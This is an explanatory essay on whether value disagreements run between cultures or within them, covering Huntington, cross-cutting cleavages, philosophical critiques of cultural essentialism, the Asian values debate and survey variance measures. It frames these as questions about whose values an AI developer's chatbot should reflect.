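# Whether value conflicts run between cultures or within them, and what this means for whose values an AI should serve

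## The question and the concepts it needs

People often speak of Western, Islamic or Chinese values, as if the members of each society mostly shared one set. A rival view holds that the important disagreements about values run through every society, so that a conservative in one country may have more in common with conservatives abroad than with liberals at home. Political scientists, psychologists and philosophers have argued over the two views for decades. The question now matters in practice to AI developers, because people in many countries put moral and political questions to the same few systems, and developers have to decide whose values the answers should reflect.

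People disagree about abortion both within countries and between them, so both views have some support. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports how adults in 25 countries answered when asked whether having an abortion is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Forty-seven percent of Americans called it morally unacceptable, as did 51% of adults in Turkey, 53% in Argentina and 42% in South Korea. In 13 of the 25 countries, the figure was between a quarter and three quarters. But it was 5% in Sweden and 93% in Indonesia, so abortion does not divide every society sharply. Disapproval of homosexuality varies just as widely, from 5% in Germany and Sweden to 96% in Nigeria, with opinion more evenly split in the United States (39%), Israel (47%) and South Korea (56%).

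Governments also take sides on abortion. Pew Research Center, the American polling organisation behind the survey, used the Center for Reproductive Rights' classification to compare abortion laws as of 2024. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria permitted abortion only when the woman's life was at risk. Israel, Kenya and Poland permitted it to preserve her health, and most of the other countries in the comparison allowed it up to some point in the pregnancy. Laws tend to be stricter where fewer people favour legal abortion, but law and opinion match only loosely. Kenya and Poland fall in the same legal category, although 81% of Kenyans call abortion morally unacceptable and only 32% of Poles do, so Polish law is a poor guide to the values of many Poles.

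### Two pictures of value conflict

Huntington's *The Clash of Civilizations?* (1993) is the best-known account of cultures as blocs. He predicted that after the Cold War the main conflicts in world politics would be cultural, between nations and groups from different civilizations, rather than ideological or economic. By a civilization he meant the broadest group people identify with, short of humanity as a whole. It is defined partly by shared language, history, religion and customs, and partly by how its members see themselves. He counted seven or eight: Western, Confucian, Japanese, Islamic, Hindu, Slavic-Orthodox, Latin American and possibly African.

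Much of his argument concerns war and alliances, but it depends on a claim about values. People of different civilizations, he wrote, have different views of the relations between God and man, individual and group, citizen and state, husband and wife. These differences took centuries to form, and he thought they were harder to compromise on than political or economic ones. His example was that a communist can become a democrat, but an Azeri cannot become an Armenian. He expected migration and trade to make people more aware of their differences. He also thought that religion was taking the place of local ties weakened by modernisation, and that non-Western elites were returning to their own traditions in reaction to Western power. Western ideas such as individualism, human rights and the separation of church and state, he wrote, often had "little resonance" elsewhere.

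Huntington recognized that people within a civilization disagree. He wrote that groups within a civilization would continue to conflict and even fight, but he expected these conflicts to be less frequent, less violent and less likely to spread than conflicts between civilizations. He also accepted that people redefine their identities, so the boundaries of civilizations move. (He thought war between Russia and Ukraine was unlikely, but war came. That bears more on his theory of war than on his view of values.) He discussed at length what he called torn countries, whose people disagree about which civilization they belong to. His examples included Turkey, Mexico and Russia, which he considered the most important. In a 1992 poll in European Russia, 40% of the public viewed the West favourably and 36% unfavourably.

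Torn countries are hard to fit into the theory, though. Huntington said that ideological conflicts are about which side you are on, whereas conflicts between civilizations are about what you are, which nobody can change. But in a torn country, people take sides over what they are. He also observed that fundamentalist movements had arisen in Christianity, Judaism, Buddhism, Hinduism and Islam, and that in most countries their active members were young, educated and middle class. He concluded that religious revival was uniting each civilization. One could equally conclude that similar people in each civilization were opposing their own secular neighbours.

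That reading leads to the opposing picture, in which value conflicts run within cultures. Disputes over abortion, gay rights, obedience to authority and the place of religion in law recur from country to country, and a national average mostly reflects how many people are on each side. Researchers have since tested Huntington's claims about values with survey data, and their results depend a good deal on which values they choose.

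### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who favour the opposing picture tend to assert three things in one breath:

1. People within a society disagree about values.
2. They disagree along the same lines in different societies.
3. Those on the same side ally with one another across borders.

A researcher can show disagreement within a society from the spread of answers in one country alone, such as the American or Turkish figures on abortion. Comparing the size of that disagreement with the differences between countries is harder and requires asking the same questions in many countries.

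To tell whether people disagree along the same lines in different countries, we have to look within each country at who holds each opinion and which opinions go together. Evans and colleagues found some patterns that recur across countries and others that don't. People who say religion is very important in their lives generally disapprove more of the nine behaviours in the survey, and people with less education disapprove more of nearly all of them. Differences between men and women are less consistent. In seven countries men were slightly more likely than women to call abortion wrong, while in Indonesia and Kenya women were more likely to. People of the same religion also hold different opinions in different countries. Ninety-three percent of Muslims in Indonesia call abortion wrong, compared with a third of Muslims in Israel. Among Christians the figure is 40% in Spain and 7% in Sweden.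 Most people without a religion in Brazil and South Africa call abortion wrong, so a secular Brazilian is much more likely to do so than a Swedish Christian.

Opinion surveys cannot establish whether groups are allied, because alliance depends on what groups do. The evidence has to come from votes, joint declarations, money and shared organisations. Groups can hold the same values without being allies. Nationalists on either side of a disputed border, for example, may be enemies because of the values they share. Groups can also form an alliance despite having different values. Huntington himself described a "Confucian-Islamic connection", in which China and North Korea supplied weapons technology to Middle Eastern states. On his account, the parties shared an interest in countering Western military power.

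### Values, cultures, countries and cleavages

A value is a lasting view of what is good, right or important. It differs from a taste, which people do not expect others to share, and from a factual belief, which evidence could in principle settle. People in different countries can disagree about whether a question involves values as well as about the answer. In Australia, 43% of adults said that gambling is not a moral issue, while 89% of Indonesians called it morally unacceptable. A value also differs from a view about what the law should be. According to ABC News' *Largest gap between Democrats and Republicans on abortion legality* (2026), 60% of Americans want abortion to be legal in all or most cases. Since 47% had called it morally wrong a year earlier, some Americans presumably hold both views.

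A culture consists of the norms, meanings and practices that members of a group pass on to one another. The group may be a village, a church or a linguistic minority. A country is a state with its territory and population, and it may contain many cultures or share one with its neighbours. Huntington distinguished the two more carefully than his reputation suggests. In his example, villages in southern and northern Italy differ in culture but share an Italian culture, which has features in common with the rest of Europe. But pollsters mostly work country by country, and "cultural difference" in published research very often means a difference between country averages.

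A cleavage is a lasting line of division that sorts the members of a society into opposed groups, such as workers and employers, or believers and secularists. Most societies have several. Two cleavages are cross-cutting when each side of one contains members of both sides of the other. They are reinforcing when they coincide, so that the same people face each other on both. Imagine two societies of 100 people, each half religious and half secular, half poor and half rich:

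| | Poor | Rich |
|---|---|---|
| **Religious** | Cross-cutting: 25 people; reinforcing: 50 | Cross-cutting: 25 people; reinforcing: 0 |
| **Secular** | Cross-cutting: 25 people; reinforcing: 0 | Cross-cutting: 25 people; reinforcing: 50 |

In the cross-cutting society, a poor religious person has 25 opponents on both wealth and religion, and shares exactly one of the two with 50 other people. In the reinforcing society, the same person has 50 opponents on both, and shares only one with nobody.

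The same distinction applies if we replace poor and rich with two countries, and religious and secular with the two sides of a value dispute. The world matches the bloc picture if these divisions reinforce each other, but if they cut across each other, both countries contain people on both sides. On abortion, Indonesia and Sweden are close to the reinforcing case, while the United States and Turkey are close to an even cross-cut. Most pairs of countries fall somewhere in between, and where a pair falls can depend on the question. Turkey and the United States are similar on abortion but far apart on homosexuality, which 80% of adults in Turkey and 39% of Americans call morally unacceptable.

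### How the idea of cross-cutting divisions developed

The German sociologist Georg Simmel introduced the idea in 1908. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*, an English exposition of his work, explains it with circles. Nation, class and a subdivision of that class are concentric circles, and many people occupy the same position within them. Clubs, scientific societies and business ties are intersecting circles, and the more of them a person joins, the fewer people share the same combination. Simmel thought this could set a person's loyalties against each other, and that it strengthened individuality.

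Political scientists adopted the idea to explain parties and democratic stability. In *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments*, Lipset and Rokkan (1967) arranged the conflicts of European history along two axes. On the territorial axis, a region or linguistic minority resists the centre. Conflicts on the functional axis cut across regions and create alliances between people with similar positions or outlooks. At one end of the functional axis they put disputes over wages and prices, which people tend to settle by bargaining. At the other end are disputes over moral right and human destiny, in which members devote their whole lives to the movement and avoid contact with outsiders. Their best example of such separation was the Netherlands, which for close to a century had Catholic, orthodox Protestant and general secular sectors, each with its own network of associations.

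Robert Dahl, a theorist of democracy, argued in *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale* (1984) that as democracy moved from the city-state to the nation-state, citizens became more diverse and the divisions among them multiplied. He recalled the argument of James Madison, one of the framers of the American constitution, that this was an advantage because political conflict in a large republic would be less likely to end in acute civil strife. The reasoning is that when divisions cross-cut, opponents on one question are allies on another, so they have a reason to stay on good terms and they hear the other side's arguments from people they otherwise trust.

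The claim is plausible, but it holds only while the divisions cut across each other. According to *Crosscutting Cleavages, Political Institutions, and Democratic Resilience in the United States (2021)*, such divisions long moderated party conflict in America. Abortion is now a poor example of a crosscutting division, since ABC News reported that the gap between Republicans and Democrats on whether it should be legal is the widest in nearly 20 years of polling. Lipset and Rokkan also placed moral disputes furthest from ordinary bargaining.

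Applying the idea to the whole world rather than one society raises another difficulty. According to *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*, Simmel counted the nation among the groups that modern associations cut across. But Lipset and Rokkan held that functional conflicts develop only after a national territory has consolidated to some degree, as people in different regions come into closer contact. The world has no common government or electorate, so values shared across borders may never lead to alliances, and any softening effect may not extend beyond national borders.

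### The surveys and the two schemes of values

Much of the evidence comes from two survey programmes. The World Values Survey began in 1981 and grew from 42 countries in its second wave to 62 in its fourth, when interviewers spoke to an average of about 1,330 people per country. Its questionnaire has about 250 questions on subjects such as religion, family, work and politics. The European Social Survey has run every two years since 2002 under strict common sampling rules. It is better suited to fine comparisons than the World Values Survey, but it covers only European countries and a few of their neighbours.

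The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values that people across cultures recognise but rank differently: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, which means concern for all people and for nature. He arranged them in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as conformity and tradition, tend to go together in people's answers, and opposite values, such as power and universalism, conflict. Two axes summarise the circle, one running from openness to change to conservation and the other from self-enhancement to concern for others. The European Social Survey measures the values indirectly by giving respondents 21 short descriptions of a person, such as someone to whom being rich is important, and asking how much that person is like them.

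The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built a scheme with two dimensions from the World Values Survey, using mainly country averages. The first dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values and draws on questions about the importance of God, national pride, respect for authority, what children should learn and whether abortion is ever justifiable. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and draws on questions about economic and physical security, happiness, trust, signing petitions and whether homosexuality is ever justifiable. Together they account for more than 70% of the cross-national variance in ten indicators. That figure covers differences among country averages, not differences among people within each country. The well-known map that plots each country as a dot on these dimensions would look the same whether individual Turks were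 clustered near Turkey's dot or spread across the whole map.

### Why an AI developer has to choose a unit

Suppose a woman in Istanbul asks a chatbot whether abortion is wrong, and its developer wants the answer to respect her values. If the developer goes by country, 51% of people in Turkey are against abortion, and a reply based on "Turkish values" would present that narrow majority as a consensus. If the developer goes by culture and classifies her as Muslim, the answer depends on whether it reflects the views of Muslims in Indonesia or Muslims in Israel. A group of people with similar values, whatever their nationality, might fit her better, but someone has to work out which group she belongs to. If the developer goes by the individual, the system has to learn her own views, and she may want things that other people have good reason to refuse.

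Cultural alignment means making an AI system's answers match those typical of a country or culture, or measuring how well they match. Researchers who pursue it have already chosen the country or culture as their unit. That choice comes before any question about whose values to follow. Researchers cannot settle it with survey data, but the data can show how much disagreement each choice of unit would hide.

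## The philosophical argument that no culture speaks with one voice

Anyone who appeals to a culture's values has to say what they are, and some of its members may object to the answer. Since the 1990s, several philosophers have argued that this difficulty arises for cultures generally. They blame it on cultural essentialism, the belief that a culture has a core of values that all its members hold and outsiders do not. Patten (2011) explains in *Rethinking Culture* that this belief fails because the members of any sizeable group disagree about values, and outsiders agree with some of the members.

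That much is close to common sense, and many defenders of cultural rights now accept it. The philosophers go further and argue that disagreement within a culture limits what an appeal to that culture can justify.

### Who reports a culture's values

Philosophers who say that moral codes differ between cultures rely on anthropologists' reports. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), Michele Moody-Adams examined how anthropologists arrived at those reports. As Feleppa (2000) explains in *Book Review*, she objected that anthropologists often generalised from a few informants and treated the views of some groups as authoritative while overlooking people with less power. Anthropologists who studied the same society often gave conflicting accounts of it. Margaret Mead wanted her colleagues to assume that each culture's premises are consistent, and that the average member is unaware of much of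 this consistency. These assumptions make a report of unity very hard to refute, because a member who denies the unity may just be unaware of it.

Moody-Adams also argued that people do not need outsiders to teach them to criticise their own customs. She held that a society has room for moral criticism if a practice disadvantages some group and there is good reason to think that those who benefit would not have chosen to change places. She applied similar reasoning to slavery. She thought past slaveholders chose not to find out whether it was wrong, or refused to admit that what they knew mattered morally. She called this "affected ignorance", a term she took from Aquinas. Some philosophers say instead that slaveholders were unable to see the wrong, or to act on what they saw.

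In *Undoing the ‘package picture’ of cultures*, the Indian feminist philosopher Uma Narayan (2004) objects to treating cultures as sealed packages with known contents, and examines how a practice comes to count as central to a culture. In Sierra Leone, for example, people gave up nearly all the initiation rites that used to precede female circumcision because they no longer had the time or money, yet they still see the cutting itself as preserving tradition. Narayan calls this selective labelling. Powerful people describe the changes that suit them as consistent with the culture, and the changes they dislike, often ones that would benefit women, as a betrayal of it.

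Sati is a custom in which a widow burns herself on her husband's funeral pyre. Benhabib's *The Struggle over Culture* retells Narayan's account of how the British, by asking whether sati was part of Hindu tradition, helped turn a custom that was marginal in many Hindu communities into one seen as a central Indian tradition. British officials found sati repugnant but feared unrest if they banned something religious. They assumed that scripture guides practice in Hinduism as it does in Christianity, so they asked Hindu scholars whether scripture supported it. Few texts, if any, clearly endorsed it. But during the inquiry, officials and local elites smoothed over differences between regions and castes until they had something like a single official account.

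Narayan adds that colonisers and nationalists often used the same contrasts. The British cited Indian "spiritualism" as a sign that Indians were not ready to govern themselves, and many nationalists accepted the description but called it a mark of superiority. Western self-descriptions were no more accurate. People described liberty and equality as Western values while Western states practised slavery and ruled colonies.

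Seyla Benhabib, a political philosopher from Istanbul, drew a general criticism from such cases, both in that lecture and in *The Claims of Culture* (2002). She says politicians and scholars wrongly assume that cultures are wholes with clear boundaries, and that a group's culture can be described without controversy. In her view, members know their culture through stories they tell and dispute, and it may not look like a whole to them. They may even disagree about what kind of practice they are arguing about. A headscarf may be a religious duty or a local dress code, and Muslim women in Europe are giving it new meanings. A commentary from the University of Halle calls her contrast between outsiders and insiders "somewhat naïve". That criticism has some merit, because the sati inquiry depended on Hindu scholars as well as British officials, and many insiders insist that their culture is a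 single whole.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected instead to the classification itself. In *A World Not Neatly Divided*, Sen (2001) argues that Huntington's thesis goes wrong even before the question of whether civilizations clash, because it sorts people by civilization when they also differ in politics, language, class and occupation. His later book *Identity and Violence* gives the example, quoted at length in First Things' *Diverse identity*, of a woman who is an American citizen of Caribbean origin, a Christian, a liberal, a vegetarian, a long-distance runner, a feminist and a tennis fan. If we classify her by civilization, we decide for her which of these matters most. Sen also points out in the book that most countries contain people of several religions, so a country's civilization is a poor guide even to its citizens' faith.

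Kwame Anthony Appiah agrees with much of Sen's analysis. In *Cosmopolitanism* (2006), he argues that people may disagree because they lack one another's moral vocabulary, but also because they apply a shared vocabulary differently or rank shared values differently. He thinks both sides of America's abortion dispute recognise the values at stake. If he is right, people can disagree bitterly even when they share values, so a disagreement alone does not show that they belong to different cultures.

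### The argument in steps

None of these authors states the argument in quite this form, but their work supports the following reconstruction:

1. Members of a culture interpret its norms differently and dispute them.
2. Anyone who states "the" values of the culture has to choose among those interpretations, and so takes a side in the dispute.
3. The dissenters belong to the culture too, and what they reject is the interpretation this person has chosen.
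4. So an appeal to the culture's values cannot settle what is owed to the dissenters.

Suppose a village council tells a widow that custom forbids her to inherit land. She replies that custom, properly understood, obliges the village to provide for her. She may be wrong, but if the council answers only that custom is on its side, it assumes what she disputes. If it has other reasons, such as keeping farms from being split up, it has to defend them on their merits.

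The claim that anyone who states a culture's values takes a side is too strong. A pollster who reports how many people in Turkey disapprove of abortion takes no side, but someone who calls the majority's view "Turkish values" and holds everyone else to it sides with the majority.

People do not dispute every norm, and the argument does not apply where nobody dissents, although Moody-Adams would ask whom the researcher had consulted before accepting that nobody does. Even a large majority can leave out many people. In Indonesia, the 7% of adults who do not call abortion morally unacceptable number more than ten million.

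The argument also applies to liberal societies. A British politician who defends free speech as a "British value" has given a Briton who favours censorship no reason to change her mind. The argument also bears on the charge that feminists impose Western values on other people. Narayan observes that a Western feminist may share more values with feminists in India than with conservatives in her own country, so she can often point to Indians who share her judgment of an Indian practice. But she has to know what Indian feminists have written about the practice, and to think for herself when they disagree. Indian feminists are similarly accused of having become Westernised. Oberlin College's *Issues of Multicultural and Global Feminism* summarises Narayan's answer that their ideals need not have come from the West. Even if some of those ideals did, that would not show that they were wrong.

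### What is left of cultural relativism

A cultural relativist holds that an act is right or wrong only relative to the moral code of some culture. This requires a code definite enough to permit or forbid the act. If members dispute the code, the relativist must choose whose version counts. If it is the majority's, every reformer is wrong until most members agree with her, however good her reasons. If it is the version of the elders or priests, the relativist has sided with the people in power. One could treat each faction as a culture with its own code, but factions have internal disputes too, so the splitting continues until each person has a private code. Before that point, someone who belongs to many groups, like Sen's long-distance runner, would get several verdicts on the same act.

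Narayan's *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998) argues that some forms of relativism adopt the essentialist picture of culture. Moody-Adams thinks such relativism also does practical harm. Relativists mean to show respect, but in her view they can end up treating living societies as exhibits in "a kind of culture museum" and denying their members a say in redefining their own culture. She also borrows an argument from the philosopher Donald Davidson that two people can disagree about morality only if they already agree about a good deal, since otherwise neither could tell what the other was talking about. So cultures cannot be as closed to one another as relativists often suppose.

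A cautious relativist can retreat to the claim that a culture's code settles only the questions on which its members agree. That is consistent, but it gives no guidance on the disputes people most want to settle.

Feleppa draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine to raise a difficulty for Moody-Adams. Scientists who disagree can test their claims against nature, which does not depend on how they were brought up. People who disagree about morality have no comparable neutral test, and finding dissenters in every society does not provide one. Moody-Adams may therefore be right that moral disputes do not follow the borders of cultures, but wrong to hope that reason can resolve them. A dispute between two neighbours in Istanbul could be as impossible to settle as one between two civilizations.

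### The "Asian values" debate

In the early 1990s several Asian governments made the kind of appeal that these philosophers criticise. Government delegates met in Bangkok in spring 1993 to prepare for a United Nations conference on human rights in Vienna. Their Bangkok Declaration called human rights universal, but said that states must bear in mind national and regional particularities and differences of history, culture and religion. According to *Human rights and asian values*, a digest of a lecture by Sen, the Chinese delegation played a leading role in securing that emphasis. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that "individuals must put the state's rights before their own". Singapore warned that universalism could do harm if it hid real diversity.

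The best-known advocate was Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister until 1990. In a 1994 interview with the journal *Foreign Affairs*, he said that Eastern societies see the individual as part of a family, and the family as part of a wider society. Americans, he thought, had extended the individual's freedom to behave or misbehave at the expense of public order. He was more careful than many who cited him. He denied that there was an Asian model as such, and by East Asians he meant Koreans, Japanese, Chinese and Vietnamese, as distinct from the mixed societies of Southeast Asia. (Singapore is one of those.)

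The debate over "Asian values" mixed a claim about what Asians value with a claim about who may judge their governments. The Filipino sociologist Randy David, in *Asian values and global standards*, called "Asian values" a "code word" for the principle that nations are sovereign and may evolve their own way of life. Neither claim supports the other very well. A government could object to foreign interference even if its citizens had the same values as everyone else. And citizens who prize order may not want their government to jail its critics.

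Sen (1997), in *Human Rights and Asian Values*, used history to attack the claim about Asian values. He began with Thomas Paine's complaint in 1776 that Asia had "long expelled" freedom, which shows that the idea of an unfree Asia was circulating in the West long before Asian leaders took it up. He then gave counterexamples from Asia. When a disciple asked how to serve a prince, Confucius answered that he should tell the prince the truth even if it caused offense. The Indian emperor Ashoka promoted tolerance between sects in inscriptions of the third century BC. The Mughal emperor Akbar defended religious freedom in the 1590s, while the Inquisition was still active in Europe. Sen also did not find Confucius clearly more authoritarian than Plato or Augustine. Writing on Rediff in 1998, he did not dispute that the modern form of these political ideas came from the West. He argued that both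 sides of the supposed divide have had writers for and against the ideas behind human rights.

Martin reports in *Asian Values, American Priorities* that Sen explained Asian leaders' contrary view as a chauvinistic reaction to Western attitudes of superiority. Narayan gives a similar account of Indian nationalists.

Sen's examples refute the claim that Asian traditions are authoritarian throughout, but they do not show how much weight the tolerant texts carried or what most Asians believed in 1993. Carnegie Council's *Thinking About Human Rights and Asian Values* adds Gandhi and the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen to the Asian defenders of political rights, but it grants that a serious historical comparison of the balance of concerns across regional traditions would be worthwhile. Lee could have accepted the examples and argued that Asian traditions are authoritarian on balance.

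Other Asian critics had already answered their governments. Just before the official meeting, more than a hundred non-governmental organisations from Asia and the Pacific met in Bangkok and issued their own declaration that human rights are universal and that nobody should tolerate cultural practices that violate them, including women's rights. Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident who later became president, replied to Lee in *Foreign Affairs*, citing the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who held that the people may rise up against a king who governs unjustly.

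Within about two weeks, two gatherings in the same city had publicly taken different positions on culture and rights in Asia. An appeal to "Asian values" could not decide between them, because they disagreed about what those values were. That doesn't make the activists the true voice of Asia, since Asians had not elected them to speak for the continent either.

Survey evidence partly supports both sides. In *Shared and Divergent Value Structures in Southeast Asia*, Bañez (2026) analysed World Values Survey answers from the Philippines, Myanmar, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Indonesia, using factor analysis to find sets of questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. In all six countries, questions about civil rights, free elections and gender equality formed one such set. In most of them, the statement that people obey their rulers also belonged to it. A loading measures how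 closely a question follows its set, with 0 meaning no connection, and the loading for obedience was 0.709 in Myanmar and 0.786 in Malaysia. In Indonesia, the set included religious authorities interpreting the laws, with a loading of 0.426. Many people in the region therefore seem to associate democracy with both the rights Kim defended and the order Lee wanted.

Most respondents strongly supported democratic values and had little tolerance for divorce, homosexuality and abortion. Opinions varied less in Myanmar and Indonesia than in the other four countries. Filipinos judged private matters such as divorce separately from bribery and tax evasion, while in Malaysia and Myanmar, people who were more tolerant of one tended to be more tolerant of the other.

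Bañez calls the combination of rights and order an "Asian Democracy" model, but the study included no Western country, so it cannot show that the combination is distinctively Asian. It also left out Singapore and China, whose governments led the debate. Some respondents may have rated every proposed feature of democracy highly, which would produce the same pattern. Bañez also mistakenly treats high loadings as a sign that people are polarised. A loading shows that answers go together, which can happen whether people's views are similar or far apart.

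### Sharing a culture without agreeing

Communitarian philosophers, who hold that people get their moral ideas from the communities they grow up in, had anticipated some of this. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre defined a living tradition as "an historically extended, socially embodied argument", partly about the goods the tradition pursues. If he is right, dissent within a tradition is evidence that it is alive. One of his examples was a university, whose members keep arguing about what a university should be. He would take an end to that argument as a sign that the tradition was dying.

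In his 1971 essay *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, Charles Taylor similarly distinguished sharing a practice from sharing a view. People who negotiate over wages may want opposite things, yet they all understand what it means to make an offer or break off talks. Taylor thought that such practices differ between societies, and contrasted Western bargaining between independent parties with the consensus of the traditional Japanese village. Moody-Adams would ask which villagers had described it that way. Klien, writing from Japanese studies in *Seyla Benhabib 'The Claims of Culture'*, finds Benhabib's case against pure, discrete cultures convincing but inconvenient.

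Michael Walzer comes close to conceding this argument, though his theory of justice seems at first to be its clearest target. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he wrote that a society is just if its way of life is faithful to its members' shared understandings, and he accepted that even a caste society could be just if its members really shared its meanings. But he added that when members disagree, justice requires the society to be faithful to the disagreements and provide institutions through which people can express and adjudicate them. Dissenters are therefore owed a hearing, even when others appeal to shared values.

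Walzer also explains why people keep appealing to their culture even when the appeal cannot settle anything. He argued that successful critics mostly reinterpret values their society already holds, and Moody-Adams agrees. Kim did this when he used Mencius against Lee. Each side in such a dispute draws on shared values, and a newcomer who does not know those values will have trouble following it.

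Patten doubts, though, that we can use shared meanings to tell where one culture stops and another begins. If people who understand a practice differently belong to different cultures, then France or Egypt contains a great many cultures. But if one culture can contain rival understandings, then the whole world could count as a single culture with a lot of disagreement in it. People also need very little common ground to argue, and even strangers from different countries can do it. Davidson's point counts against the communitarians, because the agreement that makes moral dispute possible extends across cultures too.

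The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argues in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) that culture is valuable because it gives people a context of choice. Its language and institutions present people with ways of life and help them understand what each would mean, so those who lose their culture lose some of their ability to choose. This reason for valuing a culture does not depend on its members agreeing, since a woman who wants to break with her community's customs needs that context as much as her conservative brother does. Kymlicka therefore supports protecting minorities from the majority's decisions, but not letting a minority restrict the basic liberties of its own members.

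Benhabib replied that no single system of beliefs and practices covers a whole society as Kymlicka's account requires. She is probably right, but languages and school systems do exist, and a state can destroy them. We can't decide whether to protect cultures just from the fact that they mix and change. In *The unsettled and unsettling claims of culture*, Kompridis (2006) objects to the normative conclusions Benhabib drew from this mixing.

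### Whether a divided society can still be distinctive

Kymlicka separates a culture's structure, which can persist, from its character, which changes. His example is Quebec, which changed rapidly during the Quiet Revolution of the 1950s and 1960s but remained the same culture. Patten accepts the example but objects that Kymlicka never says how to recognise a structure. He proposes that people share a culture when the same institutions and practices formed them, and when those differ from the ones that formed other people. He compares this to how many biologists define a species, by descent and reproductive isolation rather than by a list of traits.

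He tests the idea on Misael, a member of the Machiguenga people in the Peruvian Amazon, who moved his family to the river town of Boca Manu because the school there was better. His children will grow up speaking Spanish among teachers, employers and neighbours who are mostly not Machiguenga. If enough families choose to do the same, the culture will disappear. In Quebec, by contrast, French speakers went on raising and teaching a new generation of French-speaking Quebecers, so the culture continued although its values changed dramatically.

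Patten's account leaves plenty of room for disagreement within a culture. Brothers and sisters react differently to the same upbringing, and people who went through the same schools may embrace what they learned there, rebel against it or ignore it. A society can therefore be divided and still distinctive. But because a culture in Patten's sense can survive a change in all of its values, nobody can infer a moral code from it. His account also leaves open who speaks for a culture. On his view, a culture continues as long as its members control how newcomers grow up, so the question becomes who teaches them, and in many societies the people who run the schools are not the ones who dissent.

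Societies can also differ in how opinion is divided and in what people argue about. Opinion on abortion is noticeably different in Sweden and Indonesia, although neither country is unanimous. France and Turkey have both had long political disputes over headscarves in education, because both have a strict tradition of secular government. Headscarves have caused much less trouble in Britain, which has an established church.

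The argument still holds after these replies, but in a limited form. It shows that no one can treat a spokesman's account of a culture as the view of everyone in it, or use that account alone to answer a member who disagrees. It does not show that cultures are unreal, that they are all equally divided, or that a state may let a minority's language die. A majority may still have a good case for getting its way on many questions, such as which days are public holidays or what language the courts use. But that case rests on numbers, fairness or convenience, and the minority can contest it on those terms without their membership in the culture being questioned.

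## How much people differ within countries and between them

Even if no society is unanimous, its internal disagreements could be small compared with its differences from other societies. Survey researchers usually compare the two with a single percentage, the between-country share of the variation in people's answers. Their estimates, averaged over many questions, range from about 1% to about 20%. Critics of the idea of national culture often conclude that nationality hardly matters to people's values. Defenders accept most of the figures but reject that conclusion, partly because the percentage is easy to misread.

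### Splitting the variation

Variance measures how widely answers are spread. To calculate it, take each answer's distance from the average, square it, and average the squares. When the people come from several countries, the total divides exactly into two parts:

total variance = between-country variance + within-country variance

The between-country part is the variance that would remain if everyone gave the average answer of their own country. The within-country part is the variance of people's answers around those averages. The between-country share is the between-country part divided by the total. Psychologists call this share the intraclass correlation because it equals the expected correlation between the answers of two people picked at random from the same country. It ranges from 0, when people from the same country are no more alike than any two people in the survey, to 1, when everyone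 in a country gives the same answer.

If 60% of people in one country answer yes to a yes/no question and 40% do in another country of equal size, half of all the people in the two countries answer yes. With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the variance of the answers is the proportion who say yes times the proportion who say no. The total variance is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the variance within each country is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The remaining 0.01, or 4% of the total, lies between the countries.

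The fixation index, or F_ST, a measure from genetics, gives the same figure. Two people drawn at random from the combined population disagree 50% of the time. Two people from the same country disagree 48% of the time, because in a country split 60 to 40, the chance of a yes followed by a no is 0.6 × 0.4, and so is the chance of a no followed by a yes. F_ST is the proportional drop from 50% to 48%, which is 2 points out of 50, or 4%. On yes/no questions, F_ST always equals the between-country share of variance.

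| Approval in the two countries | Between-country share | Two compatriots disagree | Two people from different countries disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% and 40% | 4% | 48% | 52% |
| 75% and 25% | 25% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 90% and 10% | 64% | 18% | 82% |

In this example the share is the square of the gap between the countries. A gap of 20 percentage points gives 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and a gap of 80 points gives 64%. Squaring makes moderate gaps look tiny. With 60% support in one country and 40% in the other, a law would pass comfortably in a referendum in the first and fail in the second, although 96% of the variation lies within the countries. But anyone who guessed a stranger's answer from her nationality would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A small share is therefore a reason for caution about individuals, but it doesn't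 show that the two countries want the same thing.

The share of variation that lies between countries also depends on which countries are in the sample. On abortion, the survey by Evans and colleagues found 5% disapproval in Sweden and 93% in Indonesia. If we count those two countries equally, about 77% of the variation lies between them. For the United States and Turkey, where disapproval was 47% and 51%, the share is less than 0.2%. So a survey of 19 European countries and a survey of 60 countries around the world can give different shares for the same question without either being wrong.

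### Small shares from large surveys

Much of the research on national culture follows the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who compared IBM employees across countries in *Culture's Consequences* (1980). He scored countries on four dimensions: power distance (how far people accept inequality of power), individualism, masculinity (his name for preferring competition and success to care and quality of life), and uncertainty avoidance. Many later researchers used a person's nationality as a measure of their values, though Hofstede's own figures gave little support for doing so. McSweeney points out in *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) that Hofstede reported that nationality accounted for only 4.2% of the total variance in individual answers. Gerhart and Fang recalculated the share from his data in 2005 and got roughly 2% to 4%.

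Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies that measured Hofstede's four dimensions in 32 countries and regions. Depending on the dimension, 16% to 21% of the variance was between countries, and about 80% was within them.

That 80% describes how far samples from the same country differ, not how far individuals do, because each data point in the analysis is the average of a whole sample, such as a group of students or managers. Averaging removes most of the variation among individuals, so one might have expected samples from the same country to be much more alike than they were. But the samples differed in ways that whole populations would not. One study might have questioned students and another top managers, with a different questionnaire and in a different decade. To make the questionnaires comparable, Taras and colleagues standardised the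 scores within each type of questionnaire. If researchers had used one type mainly in a few similar countries, this step would have removed some real national differences along with the artificial ones. The average respondent was 29 years old with 14 years of education, so the respondents were not a cross-section of any country's population.

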